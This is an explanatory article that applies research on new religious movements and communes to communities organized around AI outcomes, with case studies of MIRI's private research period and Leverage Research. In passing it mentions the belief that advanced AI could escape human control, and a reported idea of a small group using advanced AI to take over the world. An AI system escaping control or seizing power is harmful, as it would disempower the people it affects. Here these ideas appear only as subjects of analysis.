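# Group dynamics and insularity in communities organized around AI outcomes

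## The communities in question and what research on new religious movements found

Several communities have formed around beliefs about where artificial intelligence is heading. In some, members believe that advanced AI could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone, and that making it safe is therefore more urgent than almost any other work. Others are made up of people who expect AI to end disease and scarcity, and who see those trying to slow it down as the real danger. People in either kind of community can end up organizing their careers, friendships and living arrangements around the belief, and critics and former members have compared the result to a religion or a cult.

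For more than half a century, sociologists have studied groups that ask a lot of their members, mostly new religious movements (religious groups of recent origin outside the established churches) and communes, both religious and secular. Their research bears on how people in such groups behave, but it cannot settle whether the members' beliefs are true, since insular and open communities alike can be right or wrong about AI.

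### Four overlapping communities

The rationalist community grew around essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, began publishing in 2006 on how people reason badly and how they might do better. Yudkowsky posted them first on the blog Overcoming Bias and from 2009 on LessWrong, the forum that became the community's meeting place. The essays teach probability and the psychology of bias. They also argue that a machine much smarter than people would, by default, pursue aims that leave no room for them. Before coming to this view, Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of such a machine. The institute's work shifted to the dangers only some years later. Most LessWrong readers only read the site, but a smaller number moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, where they live in group houses, work for one another's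 organizations and date one another.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, an Oxford group whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Early effective altruists mostly gave to global health. Many later concluded that preventing a catastrophe from AI would help more people than malaria nets could, and the movement became a major source of money for AI safety. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

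The AI companies are a looser fit. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and now belongs to Google. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a group of its former employees started Anthropic in 2021. From the start, their founders talked about building machines that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, and making sure this goes well for everyone. Many employees joined because it was a good job, while others joined for the mission. Among those who do alignment research (technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), a fair number came from rationalist or EA circles.

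Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022, and its name mocks effective altruism. Its adherents believe that AI and technology should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known proponent posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* identified him in 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The movement has no membership roll, and its adherents need to do little beyond posting.

These circles share people and money. Someone might discover AI risk on LessWrong, win a grant from an EA funder and later join a safety team at Anthropic, while living with two people who did the same. Accelerationists hold different beliefs, though many of them work in the same city and industry as the people they argue with. All these groups have vaguer boundaries than a commune, which limits how directly findings about communes apply to them.

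### The word "cult"

In the sociology of religion, "cult" once had a fairly neutral meaning. Pitchford, Bader and Stark, in *Doing Field Studies of Religious Movements*, define a church as a religious organization that supports the norms of its society. Sects and cults are both deviant religious organizations, but a sect has traditional beliefs and usually begins by splitting from a church, while a cult has novel beliefs. The label therefore depends on place. The Hare Krishna movement is a sect in India and a cult in France, and Catholicism is a cult wherever missionaries bring it to a non-Christian society.

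Almost nobody outside the field uses the word "cult" as scholars do. Pitchford and colleagues note that newspapers tend to apply it to any group outside the largest denominations, and since the mass deaths at the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana in 1978 it has suggested manipulation and danger. Most scholars switched to "new religious movement" because a term that implies wrongdoing is no use for finding out what a group does. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, prefers "independent religious tradition", because a faith that is new in one country may be ancient in another.

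A more practical objection to "cult" is that the word implies a revered leader, demanding membership, isolation and abuse all at once, though groups often have some of these features without the others. "High-demand group" refers only to a group that asks for a large share of its members' time, money, relationships or private thoughts. It can describe a secular group, such as a startup, as well as a religious one, such as a monastery.

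### Charisma

The German sociologist Max Weber studied why people obey. Some rulers rely on custom, and others on legal rules that define an office. Charismatic authority rests instead on followers' belief that a particular person has exceptional gifts. Weber left open whether the gifts are real, because the belief is enough to produce obedience.

Followers grant this authority when they think they have seen proof, such as a miracle, a victory in battle, or a prediction that came true. Weber thought people were readiest to see it in times of distress, when the ordinary authorities look helpless. Once followers recognize the leader, they treat obedience as a duty. The leader picks helpers for their devotion and decides each case afresh, without a salary scale or an appeal procedure. This authority is powerful but fragile, because it belongs to the person rather than to an office, and a leader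 who keeps failing may lose it entirely.

Weber called the next stage routinization. Followers want the community to outlast its founder, and the inner circle wants a dependable living from it. The founder's death usually forces them to settle who will lead next. The group can look for a successor who shows the same signs, let the founder or the disciples name one, or keep the position in the family. It can also attach the gift to the office itself, so that anyone properly ordained has it, as with a Catholic priest. Routinization also brings job titles and written rules. Growth has a similar effect. *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites Weber for the point that larger organizations write down their rules and depend less on a leader's whims.

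Charisma is hard to measure, and there is little statistical evidence on it. Among the modern American communes that Bader and colleagues studied, about a third had a recognized leader. Of those, 86 percent survived from 1995 to 2000, compared with 82 percent of the leaderless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A "recognized leader" could also be either a prophet or a treasurer, so the comparison doesn't isolate charisma. One-person rule has also become rare among communes. In a survey by Rubin, Willis and Ludwig (2019), in *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*, only ten communities reported following a sole leader, while 139 decided by consensus. Weber's account is best treated as a list of things to look for in a case history, such as who can overrule the founder and what happened when someone tried.

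### Commitment

The American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied utopian communities in the nineteenth-century United States to learn what keeps people in a demanding group. *Commitment and Social Organization* (Kanter, 1968) distinguishes three kinds of commitment. Continuance commitment is a member's sense that they are better off staying than leaving. Cohesion commitment is emotional attachment to the other members. Control commitment is acceptance of the group's norms as right. Two processes build each kind, and all six also occur in ordinary life.

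| Commitment | Process | What the member does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuance | Sacrifice | Gives up something valuable in order to belong | A junior doctor loses years of sleep and evenings, and then finds the career too dear to drop |
| Continuance | Investment | Puts in resources that are hard to get back | A lawyer buys into a partnership |
| Cohesion | Renunciation | Lets go of ties that compete with the group | A teenager in a band that rehearses nightly stops seeing old friends |
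| Cohesion | Communion | Shares work, meals and rituals | A rowing crew trains at dawn and has breakfast together |
| Control | Mortification | Exposes faults and accepts a humbler self-image | An army recruit takes a sergeant's criticism in front of the platoon |
| Control | Surrender | Hands over judgment to something greater | A newcomer to Alcoholics Anonymous turns to a "higher power" |

In her 1972 book, Kanter renamed the last process transcendence. A commitment mechanism is a concrete practice that starts one of the six processes, such as a rule against outside friendships or a requirement to sign over property. Kanter found that communities that lasted generally used more of these practices than those that soon collapsed.

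Kanter's sample was small, though, at 30 communes, and "lasted" meant surviving for 25 years. Rubin and colleagues summarize later scholars' criticisms that Kanter counted mechanisms without weighing how strongly each one bound people, and recorded communes as celibate even if they had tried celibacy only for a while. When the sociologist John Hall reanalyzed the data in 1988, he found that two routes to commitment stood out, a shared ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers. Bader and colleagues add that every commune in the sample that reached 25 years was religious. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effects of the practices from those of religion.

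Costly signaling theory is one explanation for why hard demands might help a commune survive. Members share the harvest whether or not they worked for it, so each has a motive to coast, and if enough people do, the commune fails. Costly signals are acts that show loyalty because an uncommitted person would not do them. The anthropologists Sosis and Alcorta argue that believers find long prayers and odd clothes worth the trouble but freeloaders do not, so the demands keep freeloaders away and the remaining members can trust one another with less policing.

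Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, 30 of them religious and 53 secular. From historical accounts, they counted how many of 22 kinds of restriction each commune imposed, including rules about coffee, jewelry and hairstyle, celibacy, limits on contact with outsiders and the surrender of belongings. Religious communes imposed 7.0 on average, and secular ones 3.0. Across the whole sample, communes with more restrictions lasted longer, even after adjustment for population and revenue. When Sosis and Bressler analyzed the two groups separately, the relationship was statistically significant among religious communes (p < 0.001) but not among secular ones (p = 0.31).

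Sosis and Alcorta borrow an explanation from the anthropologist Roy Rappaport. Religious ritual rests on claims that nobody can check, so events can't refute them, while members of a secular commune that promises a better life on earth can soon see whether it delivers. They acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete, since fraternities and boot camps bind people through hardship without theology. More mundane explanations are also possible. Long-lived communes leave fuller records, in which historians will find more rules. Secular communes also mostly failed early, which leaves little variation in lifespan to explain. In an older study of 143 communes that Bader and colleagues cite, only 17 percent of the secular ones lasted ten years, compared with 63 percent of the religious ones. Beliefs about AI fall somewhere between these two cases, because they concern this world and can eventually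 be checked against events, but possibly not for years.

An experiment in Israel gives the theory better support, because it compares people who live under nearly the same arrangements. Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray*, had pairs of anonymous members of the same kibbutz play a game over an envelope holding 100 shekels. Each player said how much to take out. If the two requests came to more than 100, both got nothing. Otherwise each kept the amount requested, and the remainder was increased by half and split equally, so the pair earned more by taking less. Religious men who attended synagogue every day showed the most restraint. Religious men who attended less often showed no more restraint than religious women, who have no duty to pray together. If religious kibbutzim simply screened for cooperative people, all their members should have shown similar restraint, so daily communal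 prayer itself seems to matter. However, the experiment can't rule out that more cooperative men are more likely to attend.

Bader and colleagues found a contrary result among modern communes. They traced 454 communes listed in a 1995 directory and found that 85 had disbanded by 2000. Religious communes had a higher survival rate, at 86 percent against 78 percent for the others. But religion had no significant direct effect once the researchers controlled for other characteristics in a regression on the 233 communes with complete data. Size, age and land ownership predicted survival, and owning the land multiplied the odds of survival by about two and a half. Several practices from Kanter's scheme (joining fees, shared income, shared meals) made no significant difference either.

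This weakens the older claim but does not disprove it. The religious communes in the sample were about three and a half years older on average than the secular ones, and if religion had helped them reach that age, controlling for age hides part of its effect. The directory lists only nonviolent groups that let members leave, and it omits Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the most demanding communities. The regression also pools religious and secular communes, so it could easily miss an effect of strictness confined to the religious ones. Still, neither study found that heavy demands help a secular group survive. A secular community that asks a great deal of its members should therefore have a better justification than that it would otherwise fall apart.

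The *Commitment and Community* episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations summarizes a distinction from Kanter's 1972 book between retreat communes, whose members mainly wanted to get away from society, and service communes, whose members wanted to repair it. Retreat communes tended to fail because members who shared a dislike of the outside world did not necessarily agree on how to live. Service communes chose their members and projects more carefully and kept their commitment longer. Most AI safety organizations are of the service kind, at least by intention.

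### Schism

People committed to the same cause can still have a schism, in which part of the group leaves to form a rival body. Some traditions produce many schisms. J. Gordon Melton counted more than 750 Protestant groups in North America alone, according to the encyclopedia entry *Religious Movements*. Yet Lewis and Lewis remarked in *Sacred Schisms* that nobody had systematically analyzed schisms in general.

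Older theories trace schisms to divisions that existed before any quarrel. H. Richard Niebuhr argued in 1929 that American denominations multiplied along lines of race, class and region. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge agreed that such divisions matter but added that activists have to exploit them, building a faction out of people who already have more to do with one another than with the rest of the group. Differences in money and status are a common source of division. Pitchford and colleagues describe how members who prosper want a religion that lets them enjoy their wealth, and usually have the influence to relax the doctrine. Those who preferred the strict version may then leave and found a sect. Other scholars have pointed to the youth of a group, the death of a charismatic leader, or the presence of more than one legitimate source of authority.

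Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, tested several explanations for schism on 178 denominations and 68 schisms. A year after its founding or a merger, a denomination split at about five times the rate of one that had just been through a schism. By the twentieth year, this early risk had fallen to about a quarter of its starting level. Large denominations split more often. Denominations that belonged to the liberal federation of churches split at less than a third of the rate of the others, and Sutton and Chaves read membership as a sign of tolerance for disagreement. Wars, immigration and a wave of schisms elsewhere had no detectable effect.

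Sutton and Chaves argue that denominations split because people rebel when someone tries to consolidate authority over them. American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since 1784 and had lived with a compromise since 1816. They split only in the 1840s, after the church's General Conference tried to enforce one side by moving to oust a southern bishop who had acquired slaves through inheritance and marriage. Sutton and Chaves suspect that political parties and social movements behave similarly because they also depend on voluntary commitment, but their data cover only established Protestant bodies with at least a thousand members.

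The evidence on which ties give way comes from much smaller groups. In the 1960s Samuel Sampson spent a year in a Roman Catholic monastery while the monks quarreled over the reforms of the Second Vatican Council. Everton maps whom the 18 monks said they liked at three points that year and shows that they formed three tight clusters as the quarrel developed. The monastery expelled four monks, several more left, and four remained in the end. Friendships lined up with opinions, but it is hard to tell from three snapshots which came first.

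Affection among members does not protect a group from breaking up. Benjamin Zablocki asked members of American communes to describe their relationship with every other member, then ranked the communes by the share of ties that both people called loving. None of the communes in the two lowest categories broke up, but 60 percent of those in the highest did. Turnover rose from 28 percent in the lowest category to 65 percent in the highest. Everton, drawing on Stark, attributes this to jealousy, because love is hard to give out equally. The finding may be uncomfortable for communities whose members work, live and sleep together.

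### Recruitment and insularity

Research suggests that people join new religions more through personal ties than because the doctrine persuades them. In the early 1960s John Lofland and Stark watched the first American followers of the Unification Church, better known as the Moonies, and found that most converts were people whose ties to members had become stronger than their ties to everyone else. Stark and Bainbridge later found the same pattern among Mormons, who gained far more converts through friendship than by knocking on doors. Everton reports that 83 percent of the people in Marc Sageman's study of the global jihadist movement had joined through some social tie. An earlier post of the same name, *Networks and Religion* (2014), gives figures from a study by David Snow and colleagues, in which all but one of the movements drew over half their members from friends and family, and several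 drew over 90 percent. The exception was the Hare Krishnas, who had to break off outside ties and so had few friends left to invite.

Pitchford and colleagues warn that converts' own accounts tend to feature a search for truth and leave out personal ties, such as a roommate in the group. Stark, one of Pitchford's co-authors, conceded that the Moonie study had gathered far too little data on people who spent time with the group but never joined. Without that data, nobody can say how much a friendship raises the chance of conversion. Much of the work on closed networks also comes from Stark and a circle of co-authors, but too many other researchers have reported the same finding to dismiss it for that reason.

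Joining through friends is normal and isn't a sign that something is wrong with a group. Problems start when members lose their ties to people outside it. Insularity is the degree to which members get their information, judgment, money and companionship from inside the group. An old survey question measures part of it: are at least three of your five closest friends members of your congregation? In the data that Everton reproduces from the San Francisco area in the 1960s, 22 percent of people in the most conventional Protestant churches said yes, compared with 39 percent of Mormons and 83 percent of Seventh-day Adventists. Everton expects new faiths to be less closed than sects because they attract educated people, who usually keep a wider circle of acquaintances.

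A closed group changes what its members find believable in several ways. The simplest is deference, which means adopting a belief because a trusted person holds it, without checking the reasons. When every trusted person belongs to the same group, their agreement feels like independent confirmation even if they all got the idea from one source. Doubt also becomes riskier, because in a dense network everyone hears about everyone else, members punish the half-hearted through gossip, and a dissenter could lose all of their friendships at once. When like-minded people deliberate together, their views also converge on a more extreme version of what they already thought, an effect the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls group polarization.

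Departures add to this. Stark and Bainbridge studied a doomsday group that had formed largely along family lines. They found that 14 percent of the leaders' direct kin left, compared with 25 percent of those related only to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. The people with the most outside contact are the most likely to leave and the most likely to bring in objections. After they leave, the group's average conviction rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

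How far this can go is disputed. Everton links isolation to violence through cases such as the Peoples Temple, the Branch Davidians and the Hamburg cell behind the September 11 attacks, but calls most of that evidence anecdotal. The Hamburg network tightened only modestly, from 18 percent of possible ties in 1996 to 22 percent in 1999. These groups were also all selected because they ended in violence, while other closed groups, such as the Amish, are peaceful. Isolation seems more likely to remove a restraint on violence than to cause it.

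### Why brainwashing lost support

The journalist Edward Hunter popularized the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe Chinese Communist indoctrination. In the 1970s some psychologists and frightened parents applied it to the Moonies and similar groups. According to this theory, a group wears down a recruit's will through isolation, exhaustion and repetition until the recruit is no longer choosing to join or stay. Some parents hired "deprogrammers" to seize their adult children and argue them out of the faith.

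Most sociologists of religion gave up the theory of coercive persuasion because the supposed technique hardly worked. Pitchford and colleagues point to the high drop-out rates of new religious movements, whose members often leave by choice. Eileen Barker, who studied the Unification Church in Britain, reported in 1984 that roughly nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops never joined. The network studies had offered a more ordinary explanation of why the rest joined. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a task force report on coercive persuasion, saying it lacked scientific rigor.

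Zablocki, one of a minority who held out, argued in the late 1990s that critics had refuted the wrong claim. Recruitment might well be voluntary, but researchers still had to explain why some people later found it so hard to leave. He proposed to study this through exit costs, meaning what a member loses by leaving, whether income, housing, friends, status or purpose. Studying these losses requires no theory of mind control. The Morrisites, a nineteenth-century offshoot of the Mormons, lost only a few dissenters during a series of failed prophecies. According to Pitchford and colleagues, many of those who stayed had recently arrived from Europe and knew nobody outside the group. They also report that anyone who left had to give up their property and often faced threats of violent death.

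## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: a founder's authority over a research agenda

Before AI safety had training programs or well-paid jobs, many people came to it by reading Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of the field's most prominent researchers credit his writing with their decision to join. He wrote the blog essays that readers call the Sequences, as well as *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes the fan fiction as his main recruiting tool. Readers could also attend workshops at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which members of the LessWrong community founded in Berkeley in 2012. A few went to work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of them, Jessica Taylor, finished a master's degree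 at Stanford with job offers from Google and MIRI. She joined MIRI in 2015, for less money, because alignment seemed more important.

Some people around MIRI believed that Yudkowsky had exceptional gifts. In Weber's account, charismatic authority starts with such a belief. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor writes that several people told her there would have been no real chance of saving the world without him. When she doubted that human-level AI was close, someone replied that she must think herself a better reasoner than Yudkowsky. She later added that Yudkowsky would reject this way of arguing. She also recalls Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, complaining that a critic was making a MIRI employee "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community needed to agree on its leader. Salamon said years later that she had been worried about bias,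 because the critic prompted only downvotes.

Evidence that people obey Yudkowsky is harder to find. Ozy Brennan (2025), in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, reports that he has kept his distance from community-building, including the first rationalist group house and the organization that now runs LessWrong. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, discourages social isolation and rarely tells his fans to do anything. This is an insider's view, since Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, though the article harshly criticizes other people in the community.

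Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* (2024) that from about 2006 to 2012 the institute's main aim was to establish communities, including the rationalist one. Yudkowsky seems to have contributed by writing and left the group houses and meetups to others.

Much of the deference may have come from readers themselves. Brennan reads the Sequences as implying that anyone who learns to think better can become brilliant and help shape humanity's future. People drawn by that promise often want a trustworthy authority to change how they think and give them a part in the plan. Taylor told Brennan that rationalists do outsource their thinking, "but not to the typical authorities."

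Yudkowsky's authority over some followers came from charisma, but he seldom used it to give orders, and readers can check an essay's argument, unlike a miracle. Inside MIRI he had a more ordinary power, because he helped decide what the researchers worked on.

### The founders' picture of the problem

Yudkowsky thought that people hoping to control a superhuman AI were like people planning a Moon landing before anyone had worked out Newton's mechanics. If that is right, experiments on today's systems won't help much, and the basic theory has to come first. MIRI called this work "deconfusion". *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the effective altruism forum, names Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares as the writers of MIRI's first agenda, from 2014. Soares later became executive director.

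The agenda was mathematical. Textbook models treat an agent as separate from its world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI would be part of the world, smaller than it, and would have to reason about itself. One resulting problem is how to be uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes a reasoner who already knows every consequence of what it knows, so the claim that the billionth digit of pi is a 7 must have a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say one in ten. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, is a formal method for assigning such probabilities and improving them over time.

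In 2017 MIRI added a second line of work. Soares explained in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that it grew out of his, Fallenstein's and Yudkowsky's ideas. They wanted a replacement for gradient descent, the procedure behind nearly all modern AI, in which a computer gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They expected systems trained this way to be too opaque to align.

The same diagnosis affected hiring. MIRI had required new researchers to fit extremely closely in "research taste". Soares was now relaxing this requirement, but he warned that people who weren't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't like the new work either. A small institute with an unusual theory has good reasons to hire people who find it interesting, but they are also the least likely to say that gradient descent might be workable after all.

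Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have trouble seeing progress. He wrote that, for the time being, mostly abstract arguments supported the claim that the work was reducing confusion, and demonstrations added only weak support. A field that can't easily test its ideas by experiment depends more on critics.

### Research in private

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

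MIRI's main reason for withholding research was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave two comparisons, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. It makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. A programmer can run an image classifier without thinking about probability theory, but the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of insight it would find, and publishing one like probability theory might speed up dangerous AI.

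Soares had other reasons too. Researchers said they shied away from ideas that might be dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders took time, and MIRI believed it had little time.

MIRI itself said it expected substantial drawbacks from keeping its research private, including less feedback from outside researchers, more difficulty judging potential hires, and more difficulty for donors deciding whether the work deserved support. These drawbacks reinforce one another. When research is public, an outsider who doesn't share a researcher's mistaken assumption may notice it. When it is private, only colleagues can, and MIRI had chosen many of them for thinking alike. Donors can't read the work, so they have to rely on the researchers' reputations and may keep giving even if the research is going badly. The people who had the idea then decide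 when to give up on it, and if they do, outsiders can't find out what went wrong and may repeat the mistake.

In November 2018 Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had executed it badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020 and had raised about $6.4 million by December, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Few outsiders could have known whether the money was well spent, and few can tell now which of Soares's three explanations is right.

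MIRI dropped its 2017 research without anyone forcing it to, and said so publicly. It partly credited the pandemic, when many of its researchers moved to the countryside to live and work together. MIRI reported that this led to shorter feedback cycles and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was dropping the 2017 research. A simple theory of insularity would predict fewer changes of direction in such a group. But the report is MIRI's own impression of its working habits, and open publication might have ended the program sooner.

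After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals and said their next plans would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. Their pessimism was consistent with the failure, since a failed attempt is some evidence that the problem is hard. Yudkowsky's diagnosis therefore largely survived the failure of the research based on it. Weber expected leaders to lose followers if they kept failing, but Yudkowsky's standing had never depended much on solving the problem.

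### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Taylor, who left MIRI in 2017, before Soares announced the privacy policy, says researchers were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to go to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects. By contrast, Soares's 2018 post says one aim of the policy was to let staff share ideas internally first and worry about safety later, before releasing them. MIRI may have loosened its rules in between. But if Taylor's memory is right, for a time even colleagues could do little to correct one another.

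She also writes that people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive, because they thought an honest discussion could bring it closer. After taking such ideas seriously for more than a year, she came to believe that she could destroy the world with subtle movements of her mind. In October 2017 she had a psychotic episode, which she says involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She knew of at least three others in the same social circle who had gone into psychiatric hospitals. Not all of them had worked for MIRI or CFAR, and she acknowledges that this makes it hard to hold either organization responsible.

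Taylor wrote partly in response to a former member's account of Leverage Research, a nearby organization. She thought much of what people found disturbing at Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. But she objected to making "cult" the main charge, because ordinary companies can also damage people's mental health. She didn't regret choosing MIRI over Google.

Some of Taylor's complaints concern "debugging", in which one person helps another find and fix faulty mental habits. She alleges that senior people debugged their juniors but seldom agreed to be debugged by them. She had also heard that CFAR mixed these sessions with decisions about conflicts that could end in someone leaving. Brennan is kinder about CFAR but grants that it sometimes blurred teaching, management and therapy. CFAR tested most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and kept the ones that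 seemed to leave workshop participants happier and better off. Volunteers who don't depend on CFAR for a job can more easily say that a technique is useless. But feeling better after a workshop is weak evidence of reasoning better, and tests on volunteers provide little evidence of how CFAR treated its staff.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misconstrued in places. She had described him as talking about a plan in which a small group would use advanced AI to take over the world. He said this was one concrete idea that he had no great confidence in, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor thanked him and linked to the reply from her post.

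A comment by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist bloggers, had more effect. He argued that Taylor had left out the influence of Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics, and he blamed Vassar's circle for most of the breakdowns. Vassar denied this. After the two talked, Alexander added that Vassar may not have been a central member of the group, though he still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly contributed through his ideas.

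In a follow-up post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor reported that her original post had more than 200 points on LessWrong before Alexander's comment and had since fallen to 61, while the comment had reached 382. Yudkowsky was among those who called her omission misleading. The early score suggests that the community was willing to hear serious criticism of its most prominent institute. The fall is harder to interpret, because readers may have learned something that changed their assessment, or they may have deferred to a writer they trusted on a claim he later softened.

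### Yudkowsky on how groups go wrong

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, from December 2007, Yudkowsky argued that ordinary loyalty and status-seeking are enough to make a group cultish, even without a bad idea or bad members. He wrote that any group with an unusual goal will drift that way unless it keeps working against it, much as a house in summer warms up once the air conditioning is off. He thought it better to ask how cultish a group is, and where, than whether it is a cult. He also argued that calling the cause "rationality" offers no protection, citing the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who had also rallied around reason.

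Five days earlier, Yudkowsky (2007) had proposed in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* that some groups become more fanatical after a scandal or a failed prediction because the shock tends to drive out the most skeptical members first. He named the effect after a way of cooling a gas, in which the fastest atoms escape from a trap and the slower ones stay behind. Psychologists usually say instead that members who have given up a great deal each believe harder because they can't bear to admit a mistake.

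In a hypothetical group of ten people, each member rates their confidence in the group's doctrine from 0 to 100. A scandal lowers every rating by five points, and anyone now below 60 leaves.

| Stage | Members' confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 85, 90, 90, 95, 100 | 76 |
| After it, before anyone leaves | 35, 45, 55, 65, 75, 80, 85, 85, 90, 95 | 71 |
| After three people leave | 65, 75, 80, 85, 85, 90, 95 | 82 |

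Every remaining member is less sure than before, yet the average has gone up by six points. The member at 65, once close to the middle, is now the group's leading doubter. If that person gets tired of arguing and leaves too, the average rises to 85. The effect can then reinforce itself, because newcomers and waverers hear fewer objections. Yudkowsky therefore advised groups not to expel a dissenter until well after it seems justified.

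The arithmetic is sound, but Yudkowsky's evidence was anecdotal: the split among Rand's followers after her affair with Nathaniel Branden came out, and a mailing list that moved left after its libertarians gave up. A commenter on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example* pointed out that Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier under another name. To show that the mechanism explains a particular case, a researcher would need to know what each member, including those who left, believed before and after the departures.

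Nobody has published such figures for MIRI. Taylor left in 2017, and other staff left as the private research wound down in 2020, but people who leave because a project has ended aren't necessarily the doubters. Bourgon reported a fall 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, in which the median expectation was that human-level AI was nine years away. Most answers were under ten years, but one researcher who had stayed at MIRI said 52.

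In his essay, Yudkowsky also argued for closing the field to outsiders. He cited the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a field makes real progress only once its members stop explaining everything to outsiders. Eleven years later, Soares made a similar case for privacy, comparing MIRI's early work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations. But nobody outside MIRI could check its private results, whereas anyone with a magnet and a coil of wire could repeat Faraday's experiments.

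### From private research to public campaigning

By 2023 MIRI had largely given up hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. After ChatGPT's release, it found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it had expected. That March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. In the 2024 update, Bourgon put policy and communications ahead of research, with an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI as the main goal. Bourgon had been chief executive since the previous fall, but the institute's strategy still followed Yudkowsky's view of the problem.

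The update also included a dissent from a staff member, who argued that research was MIRI's greater strength and that technical arguments grounded in experiments would persuade officials and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Bourgon kept the strategy, but outsiders could at least read the objection, whereas they could rarely read internal disagreements during the private years.

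MIRI publishes its policy work, so lawyers, diplomats and other researchers can find mistakes in its proposals, which they couldn't do with its private research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a draft treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) states the institute's current position that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), by June 2026 its governance team had six new papers due for presentation at an international conference, and its writers had started a channel for AI news and analysis.

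Campaigning brings a different pressure. In 2021 a commenter responding to Soares argued that advocates need to convince people that a problem is extremely hard, while researchers need to keep asking whether it might have an easy solution. Someone who works for an outspoken leader may hesitate to suggest one. Another commenter objected that MIRI wasn't an advocacy group, since it had said almost nothing in public for four years. That objection was fair in 2021, but it no longer applies because MIRI now puts campaigning ahead of research.

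## Leverage Research: commitment without an outside check

Leverage Research, which Jessica Taylor compared with MIRI, had a theory about people rather than machines, and its staff mostly tested it on themselves. Geoff Anders, a philosopher with a doctorate from Rutgers, founded it in 2011. In *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), the journalist Lydia Laurenson describes a plan Anders showed her, drawn as about ten boxes joined by lines. The first box read "Answer all philosophical questions" and the last "Improve the world as much as possible." In between, Anders meant to work out individual psychology, use it to understand groups and societies, and then find ways to improve them. He told Jaan Tallinn, a software billionaire, that the world's worst problems persisted mainly because people understood human behavior so poorly. Tallinn gave $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel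 gave several hundred thousand dollars.

Most of the staff ruled out AI research early on because they had concluded that nobody could do it safely. But Leverage recruited from LessWrong and ran some of the first effective altruism conferences, in 2013 and 2014. At its peak it had almost 45 people, according to a Leverage report quoted in LessWrong's *Leverage Research*. Many of them lived in a four-story apartment building by Lake Merritt in Oakland. Anders disbanded this first version of Leverage on June 30, 2019. He still runs a much smaller organization of the same name, which studies how new sciences begin.

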